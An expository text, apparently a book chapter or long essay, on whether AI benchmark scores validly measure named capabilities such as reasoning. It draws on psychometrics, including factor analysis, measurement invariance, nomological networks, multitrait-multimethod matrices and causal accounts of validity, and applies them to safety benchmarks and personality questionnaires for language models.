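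A factor that correlates with model size may still reflect a real capability. Larger models might score higher because they are more capable, in which case subtracting the effect of size removes some of the capability that evaluators want to measure. Whether to subtract it depends on the claim. A developer can leave the effect in when claiming that a large model is more capable than a small one, but has to compare models of similar size to show that a new training method improved reasoning.

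### Structure across models and within one

Factors describe differences between models, so an ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, never appears as a factor. The ADeLe Team, which develops an alternative method of evaluation, raises this objection to the whole approach. Suppose every model in a study reads English perfectly. Factor analysis will not detect reading, even though every score depends on it, because it causes none of the differences between scores. If the researchers then add weak models that read badly, a reading factor may appear, even though the original models have not changed. The population of language models changes every few months, so its factors may change too. The ADeLe Team cites this and the narrow choice of benchmarks as two reasons why different studies have found one, two or three factors.

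Haznitrama and colleagues may show how much the choice of tests matters. They tested up to ten models on visual puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on the puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, which are mainly text. With ten models, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. It is therefore a reason to include more varied tests, but not yet evidence of a separate ability.

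A factor structure found across models also need not hold within one model. Suppose arithmetic and logic puzzle scores have a correlation of 0.8 across models and the same standard deviation. A model that scores 15 points higher than another on arithmetic will then score about 12 points higher on the puzzles, on average. But if a developer trains one model on arithmetic until it gains 15 points, its puzzle score may not change at all. The correlation describes differences among models that vary in developer, size and year, and it does not show what happens when one of them changes.

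Changing a setting can also affect scores unevenly. Haznitrama and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in four models and tested them on several versions of the pattern test. The models improved on a text version with answer options, but results were mixed when they had to write the answer or look at an image. If a single quantity in each model determined all its scores, scores on the three versions should have risen or fallen together, unless the setting also affected something specific to each format.

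This limits how far a general factor can support the developer's claim. A general factor describes how a group of models differs, mainly along one dimension, while the developer claims that one particular model has a reasoning capability. The correlations across models could be exactly the same if each model solved the problems in its own way.

### Measurement invariance

When evaluators compare models from different developers, they assume that a given score means the same thing for each. The technical name for this is measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) uses a definition by the statistician William Meredith:

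F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the score, ξ is the attribute, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that once we know a test-taker's attribute, also knowing its group does not help us predict its score better.

Suppose the average score at capability ξ is 50 + 10ξ in one family of models and 55 + 10ξ in another, because the second developer trained its models on the benchmark's answer format. Two models with the same capability, one from each family, will differ by 5 points on average. Comparisons within each family remain fair, because 10 points correspond to one unit of capability in both. This weaker condition, called metric invariance, requires equal loadings but allows different starting points. If the second family's formula were 50 + 5ξ, metric invariance would fail too, and a 10-point gap in that family would mean twice as large a difference in capability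 as in the first.

A retest cannot reveal either problem. An analysis that pools all the models may also miss them, or may turn the difference between families into an extra factor. Epoch AI's second component could be such a factor. It may reflect a real difference in what Claude models can do, or some of the benchmarks may suit them better than other models of the same ability.

Researchers can look for the problem question by question. A question has differential item functioning, or DIF, if two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. With thousands of questions and several model families, some differences will appear by chance. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) guards against this by splitting the models into two halves with different owners and estimating the effects separately in each. If the effects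 were only noise, about 20% of the questions in the top fifth for one half would also be in the top fifth for the other. To find out what the questions that stand out in both halves have in common, two language models compare 50 of them per benchmark with similar questions that do not stand out. The two language models are not told which questions are which.

### Personality questionnaires

The clearest failures of invariance come from questionnaires designed for people. Psychologists have studied the factor structure of standard personality tests in large human samples, and know, for example, that people who describe themselves as talkative also tend to say they enjoy parties. When researchers give such a test to a language model and report that the model is extraverted, they assume that its answers are correlated in the same way.

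*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) checked this assumption by comparing the factor structure of people's answers to two established questionnaires with that of three language models' answers. The results suggested that the questionnaires do not measure similar attributes in people and the models, and that the models may not have those attributes at all. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* also shows that a personality test lacks measurement invariance between people and language models.

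An average score for extraversion is therefore hard to interpret, even if the model reproduces it consistently. If the items no longer correlate with one another, their average has no single meaning. It can still match the human average by coincidence. Peereboom and colleagues criticise earlier studies for comparing such averages without first examining the factor structure.

Ability benchmarks are easier to interpret because their questions have correct answers, so a score of 80% means that the model answered 80% of them correctly, whatever the factor structure. But evaluators' names for abilities also come largely from research on people. Ilić and Gignac did not reproduce the human pattern in language models, which suggests that a test of "fluid reasoning" in people may not separate that ability from others in models.

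### What factor evidence supports

Factor evidence can justify reporting a single score. If the questions in the developer's benchmark fit a one-factor model in a suitable group of models, and the loadings are similar across families, the total score is a reasonable summary of how those models differ. If the arithmetic questions and the logic puzzles form separate factors, the developer should report two scores. Neither a retest nor KR-20 can replace this check.

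A strong general factor also lets an evaluator use a model's results on a few benchmarks to estimate how it would do on others, without running them all. These predictions are most trustworthy for models and tasks like those in the original analysis. They do not require the factor to be a single cause, since Thomson's 10,000 elements would produce the same correlations and therefore the same predictions.

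The same strong factor makes it harder to claim that a benchmark measures reasoning in particular. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks that correlate as closely with tests of geography or history trivia as with each other. Their scores might reflect mathematical ability but could equally reflect something that helps with benchmarks in general.

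## Whether the attribute is the one named: nomological networks

Suppose the developer's 500 questions do fit a one-factor model, so that a single score summarises how models differ on them. Step 6 of the argument is that the attribute behind this score is reasoning and not, say, factual knowledge or skill with the answer format. Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s with attributes such as anxiety, which had no agreed standard to check a test against.

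### An anxiety test

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating can use that correlation without asking what X measures. But the correlation alone does not show that X measures proneness to anxiety. For example, X might measure academic ambition, because ambitious students would probably sweat at such news too.

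The example continues with results from further studies.

| Compared with | Correlation with X |
|---|---|
| Sweating palms after news of a failed exam | 0.50 |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | 0.45 |
| Loss of mental efficiency caused by painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
| The Taylor Anxiety scale, another anxiety test | 0.68 |
| Social class, career aims and values | Negligible |

Average scores on X also differ between groups in a sensible order. They are highest among patients with an anxiety diagnosis, followed by patients with depression, people without a diagnosis, and people with a psychopathic personality.

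The negligible correlations matter as much as the high ones. A measure of academic ambition should correlate with students' career aims and values, so the lack of any correlation makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The theory of anxiety does not predict such correlations, so these results support it.

Near-zero correlations are convincing only when the measures are reliable, so retests can support the case for validity by ruling out noise as the cause of a missing correlation.

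### The network

Cronbach and Meehl took from the philosophy of science the idea that a theoretical term gets its meaning from the laws it appears in. The laws together form a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. Six principles describe how it works:

1. To explain what something is, scientists state the laws in which it occurs.
2. These laws can connect observations with each other, constructs with observations, or constructs with each other. They may be statistical.
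3. A construct is acceptable only if some of the laws in its network involve observations.
4. Scientists learn more about a construct by adding to its network or by making parts of the network more definite.
5. Scientists should add a construct or a law if it leads to successful predictions, or if they can then predict the same observations from fewer laws. When observations do not fit, they have some choice about which part of the network to change.
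6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network connects both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although they measure the two in different ways.

To use this approach, the developer would have to say how benchmark scores should relate to other measures. For example, the scores should correlate more closely with success on planning problems than with success on trivia questions that need no reasoning.

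These other measures don't have to be perfect. People originally judged heat by touch, and the mercury thermometer was useful at first partly because it agreed with touch. Its readings then proved more consistent and fit physical laws better, so people now trust a thermometer over their own skin. A reasoning benchmark could similarly be compared at first with imperfect measures, such as experts' opinions of how well different models reason, and eventually prove better than those opinions.

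A test's predictions are better evidence that it measures the named attribute when they concern very different things. If a test of reasoning predicts scores on five other multiple-choice tests, all six could depend on skill at multiple choice. That skill would not as easily explain why the same test also predicts which models can find the flaw in a business plan.

### Similar methods and different methods

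Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this point about variety into a procedure. They describe reliability as the agreement between two attempts to measure the same attribute with methods as similar as possible, and validity as the agreement when the methods are as different as possible. The two lie on a continuum, with rerunning the same 500 questions at the reliability end. Comparing scores on two halves of the questions is slightly further along, and comparing benchmark scores with expert ratings of a model's work is much closer to the validity end.

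Every test combines an attribute with a method, such as multiple choice or ratings by classmates. Method variance is the part of the variation in scores that comes from the method. It usually recurs on a retest, so the retest correlation includes it. Campbell and Fiske separate the method's effect from the attribute's by measuring at least two attributes with at least two methods each and putting all the correlations in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

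One of their examples covers knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, with verbal and pictorial questions about each. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Mechanical, verbal | Electrical, verbal | Mechanical, pictorial | Electrical, pictorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, verbal | (0.89) | | | |
| Electrical, verbal | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Mechanical, pictorial | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
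| Electrical, pictorial | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The two tests of mechanical knowledge correlate at 0.61, and the two tests of electrical knowledge correlate at 0.51. These correlations are the convergent evidence, and both are well above zero. They should also be higher than the correlations between tests that share neither attribute nor method. Both are higher, since those correlations are 0.49 and 0.45, but 0.51 is only just above 0.49.

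Discriminant evidence also requires a harder comparison, with tests of different attributes that use the same method. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.63 and the two pictorial tests at 0.64. Both figures are higher than 0.61 and 0.51, so two tests agree slightly better if they share a format than if they share a subject. (In a matrix with three or more attributes, the attributes should also show the same pattern of correlations whichever method the researchers use.)

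The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for about 61% of the systematic variance in these scores, the verbal or pictorial format for roughly 21%, and mechanical or electrical content for roughly 11%. Campbell and Fiske point out that the general factor has no clear interpretation. It could be a real competence that helps with both subjects, perhaps from workshop experience, or it could be test-taking skill or motivation, since all four tests may have used multiple-choice questions. Only more varied methods and attributes could separate these explanations. The general factor in AI benchmarks is ambiguous in the same way.

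### Courtesy, hunger and thirst

In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82 but correlated at only 0.13 with the test's measure of courtesy.

The correlation was low partly because the word-association test was noisy; its courtesy score had a reliability of only 0.28. By the attenuation formula, two measures of the same trait with these reliabilities would correlate at no more than √(0.82 × 0.28), or 0.48. Correcting for the noise raises the correlation from 0.13 to about 0.27, which is still low. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty and at 0.76 with their ratings of drive, almost as high as the courtesy ratings' own reliability of 0.82. The children may therefore mostly have been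 rating how good an impression a classmate made.

The second failure comes from a 1937 study of animals' drives. The researchers measured hunger and thirst by how much the animals ran in an activity wheel, and the two measures correlated at 0.87. Their retest reliabilities were 0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst, so the measures agreed with each other about as well as each agreed with its own retest. Most likely, some animals run more than others whatever they need. The researchers also measured both drives with an obstruction box, which tests whether an animal will cross a barrier. Those results correlated with the wheel results at 0.48 for hunger and only 0.33 for thirst.

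If a researcher had only retested the animals in the wheel, they would have had two highly reliable measures with different names but little evidence that the measures reflected different drives.

### Reasoning and knowledge in two formats

An AI evaluator could build a similar matrix by testing reasoning and factual knowledge, each with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Suppose that in every test the named capability accounts for 40% of the variance between models, the format for 45% and random error for 15%. If reasoning and knowledge are themselves correlated at 0.5, and the format effects are unrelated to anything else, the expected correlations are

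same capability, different format = 0.40

different capability, same format = 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.65

different capability, different format = 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, open | Knowledge, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.65 | (0.85) | | |
| Reasoning, open | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
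| Knowledge, open | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | (0.85) |

All four tests have a respectable reliability of 0.85, but the multiple-choice reasoning test correlates more strongly with the multiple-choice knowledge test than with the other reasoning test. If the capability accounted for 75% of the variance and the format for 10%, reliability would still be 0.85, but the two reasoning tests would correlate at 0.75 and the two multiple-choice tests at only about 0.48.

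The matrix can look bad even when format has little effect on scores. If the shares stay at 75% and 10% but reasoning and knowledge correlate at 0.95 across models, the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.81, more than the two reasoning tests do. In this case, models that reason well also know a lot, so differences between models provide little basis for telling the two capabilities apart, even when the questions are sound.

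The open-ended questions also have to be new. If the evaluator removes the answer options from questions that leaked into the training data, models can remember the answers in both formats. This familiarity would raise the agreement between formats and look like evidence of reasoning. Two written formats are also fairly similar methods, so a stronger design would add a task such as repairing a faulty plan, which experts could mark.

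### How much of a score is valid

In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack (2021) argues that most psychologists never did the work Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Psychologists often call a measure valid without saying how valid it is, and sometimes offer its reliability as proof of validity. Schimmack's counterexample is hair length as a measure of intelligence. Like finger length as a measure of self-esteem, it is reliable but not valid.

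Schimmack wants researchers to estimate what share of a score's variance comes from the construct, and to use at least three independent methods. Two are not enough, because the correlation between them doesn't determine how strongly each one correlates with the construct. If self-ratings and friends' ratings of kindness correlate at 0.4, each might correlate with real kindness at 0.63, since 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.4. But one might instead correlate at 0.8 and the other at 0.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 is also 0.4.

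Mothers', fathers' and teachers' ratings of whether a child listens show how a third method helps. The correlations are 0.558 between mothers and fathers, 0.450 between mothers and teachers, and 0.436 between fathers and teachers. If the ratings have only one attribute in common, its share of the variance in mothers' ratings is

0.558 × 0.450 / 0.436 = 0.58

The same calculation gives 54% for fathers and 35% for teachers. The parents' shares may be too high, since mothers and fathers see the same child at home and may share mistaken impressions.

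Even this common attribute may be something other than listening. The three groups also rated how organised the children were. When different raters judged the same quality, their ratings correlated at 0.42 on average. When one rater judged listening and another judged organisation, the correlation was 0.40. In a statistical model of the data, the two underlying attributes correlated at 0.99, so the raters agreed about something but did not distinguish listening from being organised.

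In the few studies with several methods, about 30% to 50% of the variance in rating scales was valid. Cronbach and Meehl expected that researchers would often have to settle for such a range. In their example, a creativity test correlates at 0.60 with a practical problem that requires creativity, and at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is unrelated to creativity as they define it. At least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40²) is irrelevant, and tentatively at least 36% (0.60²) is relevant, so the valid share is between 36% and 84%.

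### Benchmarks with the same label

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made comparisons of this kind for 56 benchmarks, using 53 models. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a common label, such as "reasoning" or "bias", and calculated how similarly the two benchmarks in each pair ranked the models. Two benchmarks with the same label should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than two with different labels.

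The 17 capability benchmarks mostly failed the second test. Benchmarks with different labels often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks with the same label did. For example, a "reasoning" benchmark might agree as closely with a "knowledge" benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark. We would expect this if a general factor dominates the scores, and it undermines the claim that the reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning in particular.

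Many of the 39 safety benchmarks failed the first test, because those with the same label often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues caution that when two such benchmarks agree weakly, one may be invalid, or both may validly measure different things under one broad name. In some cases, as with the activity wheel, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as the way of scoring answers, agreed better than benchmarks that shared a label.

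They also examined individual benchmarks that seemed to have the wrong label. BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, is supposed to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. A model presumably needs to work out what the text implies to answer correctly, so a model that reasons better can score higher without being less biased. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a commercial model.

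### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had described a similar problem with safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They summarised models' performance on popular benchmarks as a general capability score and correlated it with the models' safety scores. According to their summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability. The title *Safetywashing* refers to the risk that developers will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

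A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with general capability, because models that understand more may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But if a score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether a developer's safety work made a difference. That requires comparing models of similar capability.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the correlation can depend on how evaluators score the same answers. They ran up to 22 models on safety benchmarks for agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model flags with the share of flagged records that are unsafe. Across 20 models, F1 correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, the benchmark of exam questions,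 but the share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless correlated at only 0.16.

F1 also has a flaw that no rerun would expose. A program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all the unsafe ones, and because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, 52.7% of its warnings are correct. Its F1 is therefore

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

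Another benchmark, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that is too weak to complete the task scores well, as does one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score of the 18 models that took all three of the main benchmarks, but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm scores did correlate at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This correlation is convergent evidence that both measure compliance with harmful requests, but not that they measure safety in general. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

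Wang and colleagues also came close to reporting a relation that did not exist. Among their first seven models, the ones that scored higher on AgentHarm seemed to be worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A nomological network based on so few models could easily consist of chance correlations.

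### Questionnaires and behaviour

Questionnaires let researchers compare a model's self-reports with its behavior. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and matched each questionnaire with a task that people might really give a model.

| Attribute | Task | Behaviour that counted |
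|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Stereotyped differences in wording |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users |
| Morality | Advise people on everyday dilemmas | Advice that favours a value, such as respect for authority |

Jung and colleagues first checked whether the models' answers were consistent. When they reworded the questions, most models kept their answers about as often as people did. When they changed the final punctuation mark of the prompt, most models kept at least 75% of their answers. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B then kept only 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% on the sexism questionnaire. The researchers describe the overall reliability as moderate.

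Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another as theory and research on people predict. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, and benevolent sexism, which portrays women as pure and in need of protection, correlated with respect for authority at 0.43. Hostile sexism correlated with concern for fairness at −0.37. Without the study's later results, these correlations would have seemed to support the questionnaires' validity.

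Questionnaire scores did not predict behaviour, however. Their correlations with the matching tasks were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models whose answers sounded less prejudiced tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with words about warmth and kindness. Within several model families, the larger models had lower racism scores but made more unequal housing recommendations.

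Campbell and Fiske's distinction helps explain why the two kinds of evidence disagree. The three questionnaires share a method, in which a model rates its agreement with a statement. Jung and colleagues suggest that openly offensive statements may trigger safety training that has no effect when the model writes a letter. A model that has learned to reject such statements would look unprejudiced on both the sexism and racism questionnaires, so their scores would correlate however the model behaves elsewhere.

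The evidence has weaknesses on both sides. With 17 models, the 95% confidence intervals for all three expected correlations include zero. The negative correlations with behaviour come from only 16 models, because one could not follow the task instructions, and from only one task per attribute. The measure of sexist language also counts "her" and "him" as words about relationships, but not "his". Letters about women use "her" where letters about men use "his", so grammar alone makes the letters about women look more stereotyped. This could affect the ranking of models on sexism, but not the results on housing or moral advice.

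### A more favourable result

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) reached a more positive conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two personality tests and 11 tests of related attributes, and examined how the scores correlated. According to Jung and colleagues, the personality scores were reliable and valid for 8 of the 18 models. In their review *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) add that when Serapio-García's team used prompts to change a model's personality, its questionnaire scores could predict how it did on a later task.

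These findings are compatible with those of Jung and colleagues, who compared models without assigning them roles. Serapio-García and colleagues put descriptions of different people in the prompt and treated the answers as if they came from a sample of people. Their correlations show that a model asked to play an outgoing person answers several questionnaires as an outgoing person would, and that the role can carry over into other tasks.

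The first study is therefore somewhat encouraging for a company that wants its chatbot to stay in a cheerful role. It does not show that one model is more extraverted than another when neither has been assigned a role. The prompt that assigns the role causes both the questionnaire answers and the later behaviour, and it has no equivalent when models are compared under ordinary conditions.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, also reported generally good validity for four older models that answered a survey about shopping recommendations. To get varied answers from each model, they filled in a random answer to the first question and then showed the model all its previous answers before each new question. A model that continues the survey plausibly will then give answers that fit together. The intention to buy was also measured by survey answers, so the study does not test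 whether the survey predicts behaviour.

The weakness may also affect questionnaires designed for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes one such questionnaire. People rated 2,500 of the models' responses to other prompts, and there was still a gap between how the models described themselves and how they behaved.

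### A network for reasoning

Freiesleben proposes that AI researchers draw up a nomological network before they write a benchmark. This would give "reasoning" a definite meaning without requiring, as Denny Borsboom's causal account does, that reasoning exists inside the model and causes its scores. The proposal has four steps:

1. Researchers specify which tasks make up reasoning and how reasoning should relate to other capabilities.
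2. They build a benchmark for each task and check it separately. The questions should represent the task, two independent benchmarks of the same task should agree, and the scores should predict any practical outcome that people intend to use them for.
3. They combine the task scores into a weighted average and test whether it is related to other capabilities as the network predicts.
4. If it is not, they revise the benchmarks or the network and test again.

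Freiesleben suggests basing the first version of the network on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted account of human abilities in which sequences, syllogisms and planning problems count as reasoning tasks. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should be positively related to working memory and unrelated to emotional intelligence.

The developer's benchmark would fall short at the first step, because it has arithmetic questions and logic puzzles but no planning problems. Testers call this kind of gap construct underrepresentation. The missing coded hate speech in Messing's toxicity example is another case.

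### Whether the network is too thin

One objection is that such networks are too sparse to give a word a single meaning. Borsboom argues that few, if any, theoretical terms in psychology get an unambiguous meaning from their network. Cronbach and Meehl had largely conceded the point in 1955. They wrote that a construct's meaning is underdetermined when much of its network is missing, and that nobody would know precisely what anxiety is until they knew all the laws about it.

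Freiesleben replies that AI researchers can build much richer networks than psychologists, because it is far easier to give hundreds of tests to one model than to one person. Richer networks would help only if the tests can distinguish reasoning from other explanations. Suppose a benchmark score has a 95% chance of correlating positively with working memory if the benchmark measures reasoning, and a 90% chance if it measures whatever helps with benchmarks in general. Finding the correlation then multiplies the odds in favour of reasoning by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Ten independent results like this would multiply the odds by about 1.7. A single result with a 70% chance under the first explanation and a 20% chance under the second would multiply them by 3.5.

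Experiments are a good source of such results. The developer could train one copy of a model on new facts and another on logical proofs. If the benchmark measures reasoning, the second copy's score should rise more, and so should its performance on planning problems that do not resemble the benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but does not improve their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability.

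### What a failed prediction means

A failed prediction does not show which part of the network is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl list three possibilities, all of which apply to the sexism results in Jung and colleagues' study. The questionnaire may not measure sexism in language models. The theory that sexist attitudes lead to sexist reference letters may hold for people but not for models. Or the study may have tested the prediction badly, perhaps because of the fault in its word list. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, and there is no general rule for solving it.

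Researchers can still narrow down the cause by checking one part at a time. They could correct the word list and score the same letters again, then try other tasks in which sexism might appear. If the corrected measures of behaviour agree with each other but not with the questionnaire, the questionnaire is the most likely cause. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers have only begun to develop good methods for designing benchmarks.

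Because the network can be revised, a developer whose reasoning score turns out to be unrelated to planning could excuse the result by announcing that planning is not part of reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl allow such changes but require researchers to test the revised network on new data. They are stricter about practical use, where they put the burden of proof on the test. A company choosing a model does not have to wait for the developer to work out whether the benchmark or the theory is wrong.

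A positive correlation across many models allows for exceptions, just as tall people are usually heavier but some are thin. Freiesleben describes a model with a very high reasoning score and a very low working-memory score as a conflict between theory and evidence, but one such model is a reason to look more closely. The prediction fails only if the relation is absent across a suitable group of models.

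### Whether a human network applies to models

The relations in a human network may depend on how people think. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, which limits how well they reason, so working memory and reasoning are related. A language model can have the whole problem in its input while it works, and its limits may be quite different. Ilić and Gignac could not fit the human ability structure to language models' scores, which is some evidence that the human network does not simply transfer to them.

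The prediction that reasoning scores will be unrelated to emotional intelligence is especially doubtful. Most AI benchmarks correlate positively with one another, so a reasoning benchmark will probably correlate with an emotional intelligence benchmark across models, even if both are good measures. Researchers would do better to predict that this correlation will be lower than the one between two reasoning benchmarks, or to compare models of similar size and age.

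Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than in humans. He would still start from the human theory, because it describes what people expect of a model when a developer says that it reasons well. Researchers can then test those expectations.

If the predictions fail, researchers can revise the network to fit language models, but doing so changes what "reasoning" means. A score might then be a valid measure of reasoning in the new sense, but customers could infer much less from it than they assume. A developer who keeps the word should say which of its usual implications do not hold for the model.

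## Whether a capability must exist and cause the score

If benchmark scores fit a nomological network, they behave as a measure of reasoning should. Some theorists ask for more. A thermometer measures temperature because warmth makes the mercury expand, and it would do so even if nobody knew how temperature relates to anything else. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) made this kind of dependence the definition of validity. On their causal account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if

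1. the attribute exists, and
2. variations in the attribute cause variations in the scores.

The developer's claim is therefore true only if models have a reasoning capability and differences in that capability cause the differences in their scores.

### Why no correlation is enough

Any lasting influence on scores can produce a high retest correlation, so a high correlation is not evidence that a capability exists or that it causes the score. Correlations with other measures are more informative, but they can also mislead. Suppose that, among 20 models, reasoning ability correlates perfectly with the number of benchmark questions seen in training. If scores depend only on having seen the questions, they still correlate perfectly with reasoning, and they correlate with planning or any other measure just as reasoning does. But improving one model's reasoning without showing it more of the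 questions would not change its score, so reasoning does not cause the score despite the perfect correlation.

A valid test can also be uncorrelated with its attribute, as with the ten models that were equally good at arithmetic. On the causal account, that test is still valid if improving any model's arithmetic would raise that model's score.

In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) point out that psychologists once judged intelligence tests by how well they predicted college grades, although the tests were never meant to measure grades. If measuring something meant only correlating with it, every test would measure many things.

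A factor model that fits well does not establish a cause either, as Thomson's 10,000 small elements of ability illustrate. The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* acknowledges this limit in its own model of capabilities, which it calls purely observational. It suggests that later studies intervene on the parts of a language model linked to each capability.

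### Validity as support for a claim

For Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends instead on how well evidence supports an interpretation of scores and its use. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a single judgement about what scores mean and about the values and social consequences involved in using them. Kane's argument-based approach is the basis for the seven steps of the developer's argument, each of which needs its own evidence.

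Borsboom and colleagues accept that researchers gather evidence for interpretations, but they distinguish validity from validation, as one might distinguish truth from verification. A test can measure reasoning before anyone has shown that it does, and a well-supported interpretation can turn out to be false.

Messick and Kane's approach lets an evaluator make progress without settling whether reasoning exists inside a model. Freiesleben argues that it defines validity so broadly that questions about measurement mix with questions about the ethics of using a test, and that it offers little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

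### Defining the capability as the score

The developer could try to avoid the dispute by saying that "arithmetic capability" just means performance on an arithmetic benchmark. This position is called operationalism, because it defines a construct by the operations used to measure it.

In the terms of classical test theory, the construct is then the true score, and every test measures its own true score perfectly. But as Borsboom and colleagues explain, each test then defines a separate construct. If the developer replaces one question, the benchmark measures a new capability. Two arithmetic benchmarks that rank models differently do not contradict each other, because they measure different capabilities. Leaked answers cannot inflate a score, since anything that raises the true score raises the capability by definition.

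A modest version of this view is more sensible. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. Accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook is a criterion, and a claim about it needs no theory of mathematical reasoning. The developer goes wrong only by establishing a claim about a criterion and then advertising a construct, such as mathematical reasoning.

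### Two models with the same arithmetic score

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 386 + 475. One model works out each sum but always makes the same mistake on the 50 that contain a certain pattern of digits. Another model cannot add but has stored the answers to 950 of the sums. Both score 95% on every run.

There are 810,000 such sums, so the benchmark covers about 0.12% of them. On a new set of sums, the computing model still gets about 95% right. The retrieving model has to guess. Even if it always answers 1,099, the most common total, it will be right only about once in 900 sums.

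On the causal account, the retrieving model's 95% does not measure an ability to add, because the model has no such ability and its stored answers caused the score. The benchmark could still be valid for a group of models that all compute their answers, so a claim of validity has to specify which models are being tested.

Kane asks what the evidence supports. Before anyone tests the models on new sums, the evidence is the same for both, so the interpretation "this model can add three-digit numbers" has the same weak support for each, although it is true of only one. The results on new sums then support it for the model that computes its answers and refute it for the model that retrieves them. Messick would also ask what happens if a company relies on the original score to choose a model for checking invoices.

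An operationalist has to say that the models have the same capability on the first benchmark and different capabilities on the second. That describes the results correctly but leaves no way to say that the first score was misleading. The operationalist could instead define the capability as accuracy on all 810,000 sums, which the retrieving model lacks. But a third model that had stored all those answers would then have the full capability and still fail on four-digit numbers. The operationalist could widen the definition again, but the only reason to do so is that "addition" already meant more than the test.

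### What to look for inside a model

New problems were enough to tell the two models apart because sums are easy to generate and their answers are known. When testing reasoning, evaluators often cannot be sure that a problem is new to the model, or that it requires reasoning. They may then want to examine how the model produces its answers, which is the aim of interpretability research.

Researchers can disable a component of a language model by setting some of the model's weights to zero or by overwriting some of its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. This is called ablation. If a component carries out addition, ablating it should lower the computing model's accuracy on both old and new sums, but not affect unrelated tasks such as naming capital cities. Ablating stored answers should ruin the retrieving model's benchmark score and leave the computing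 model's score unchanged.
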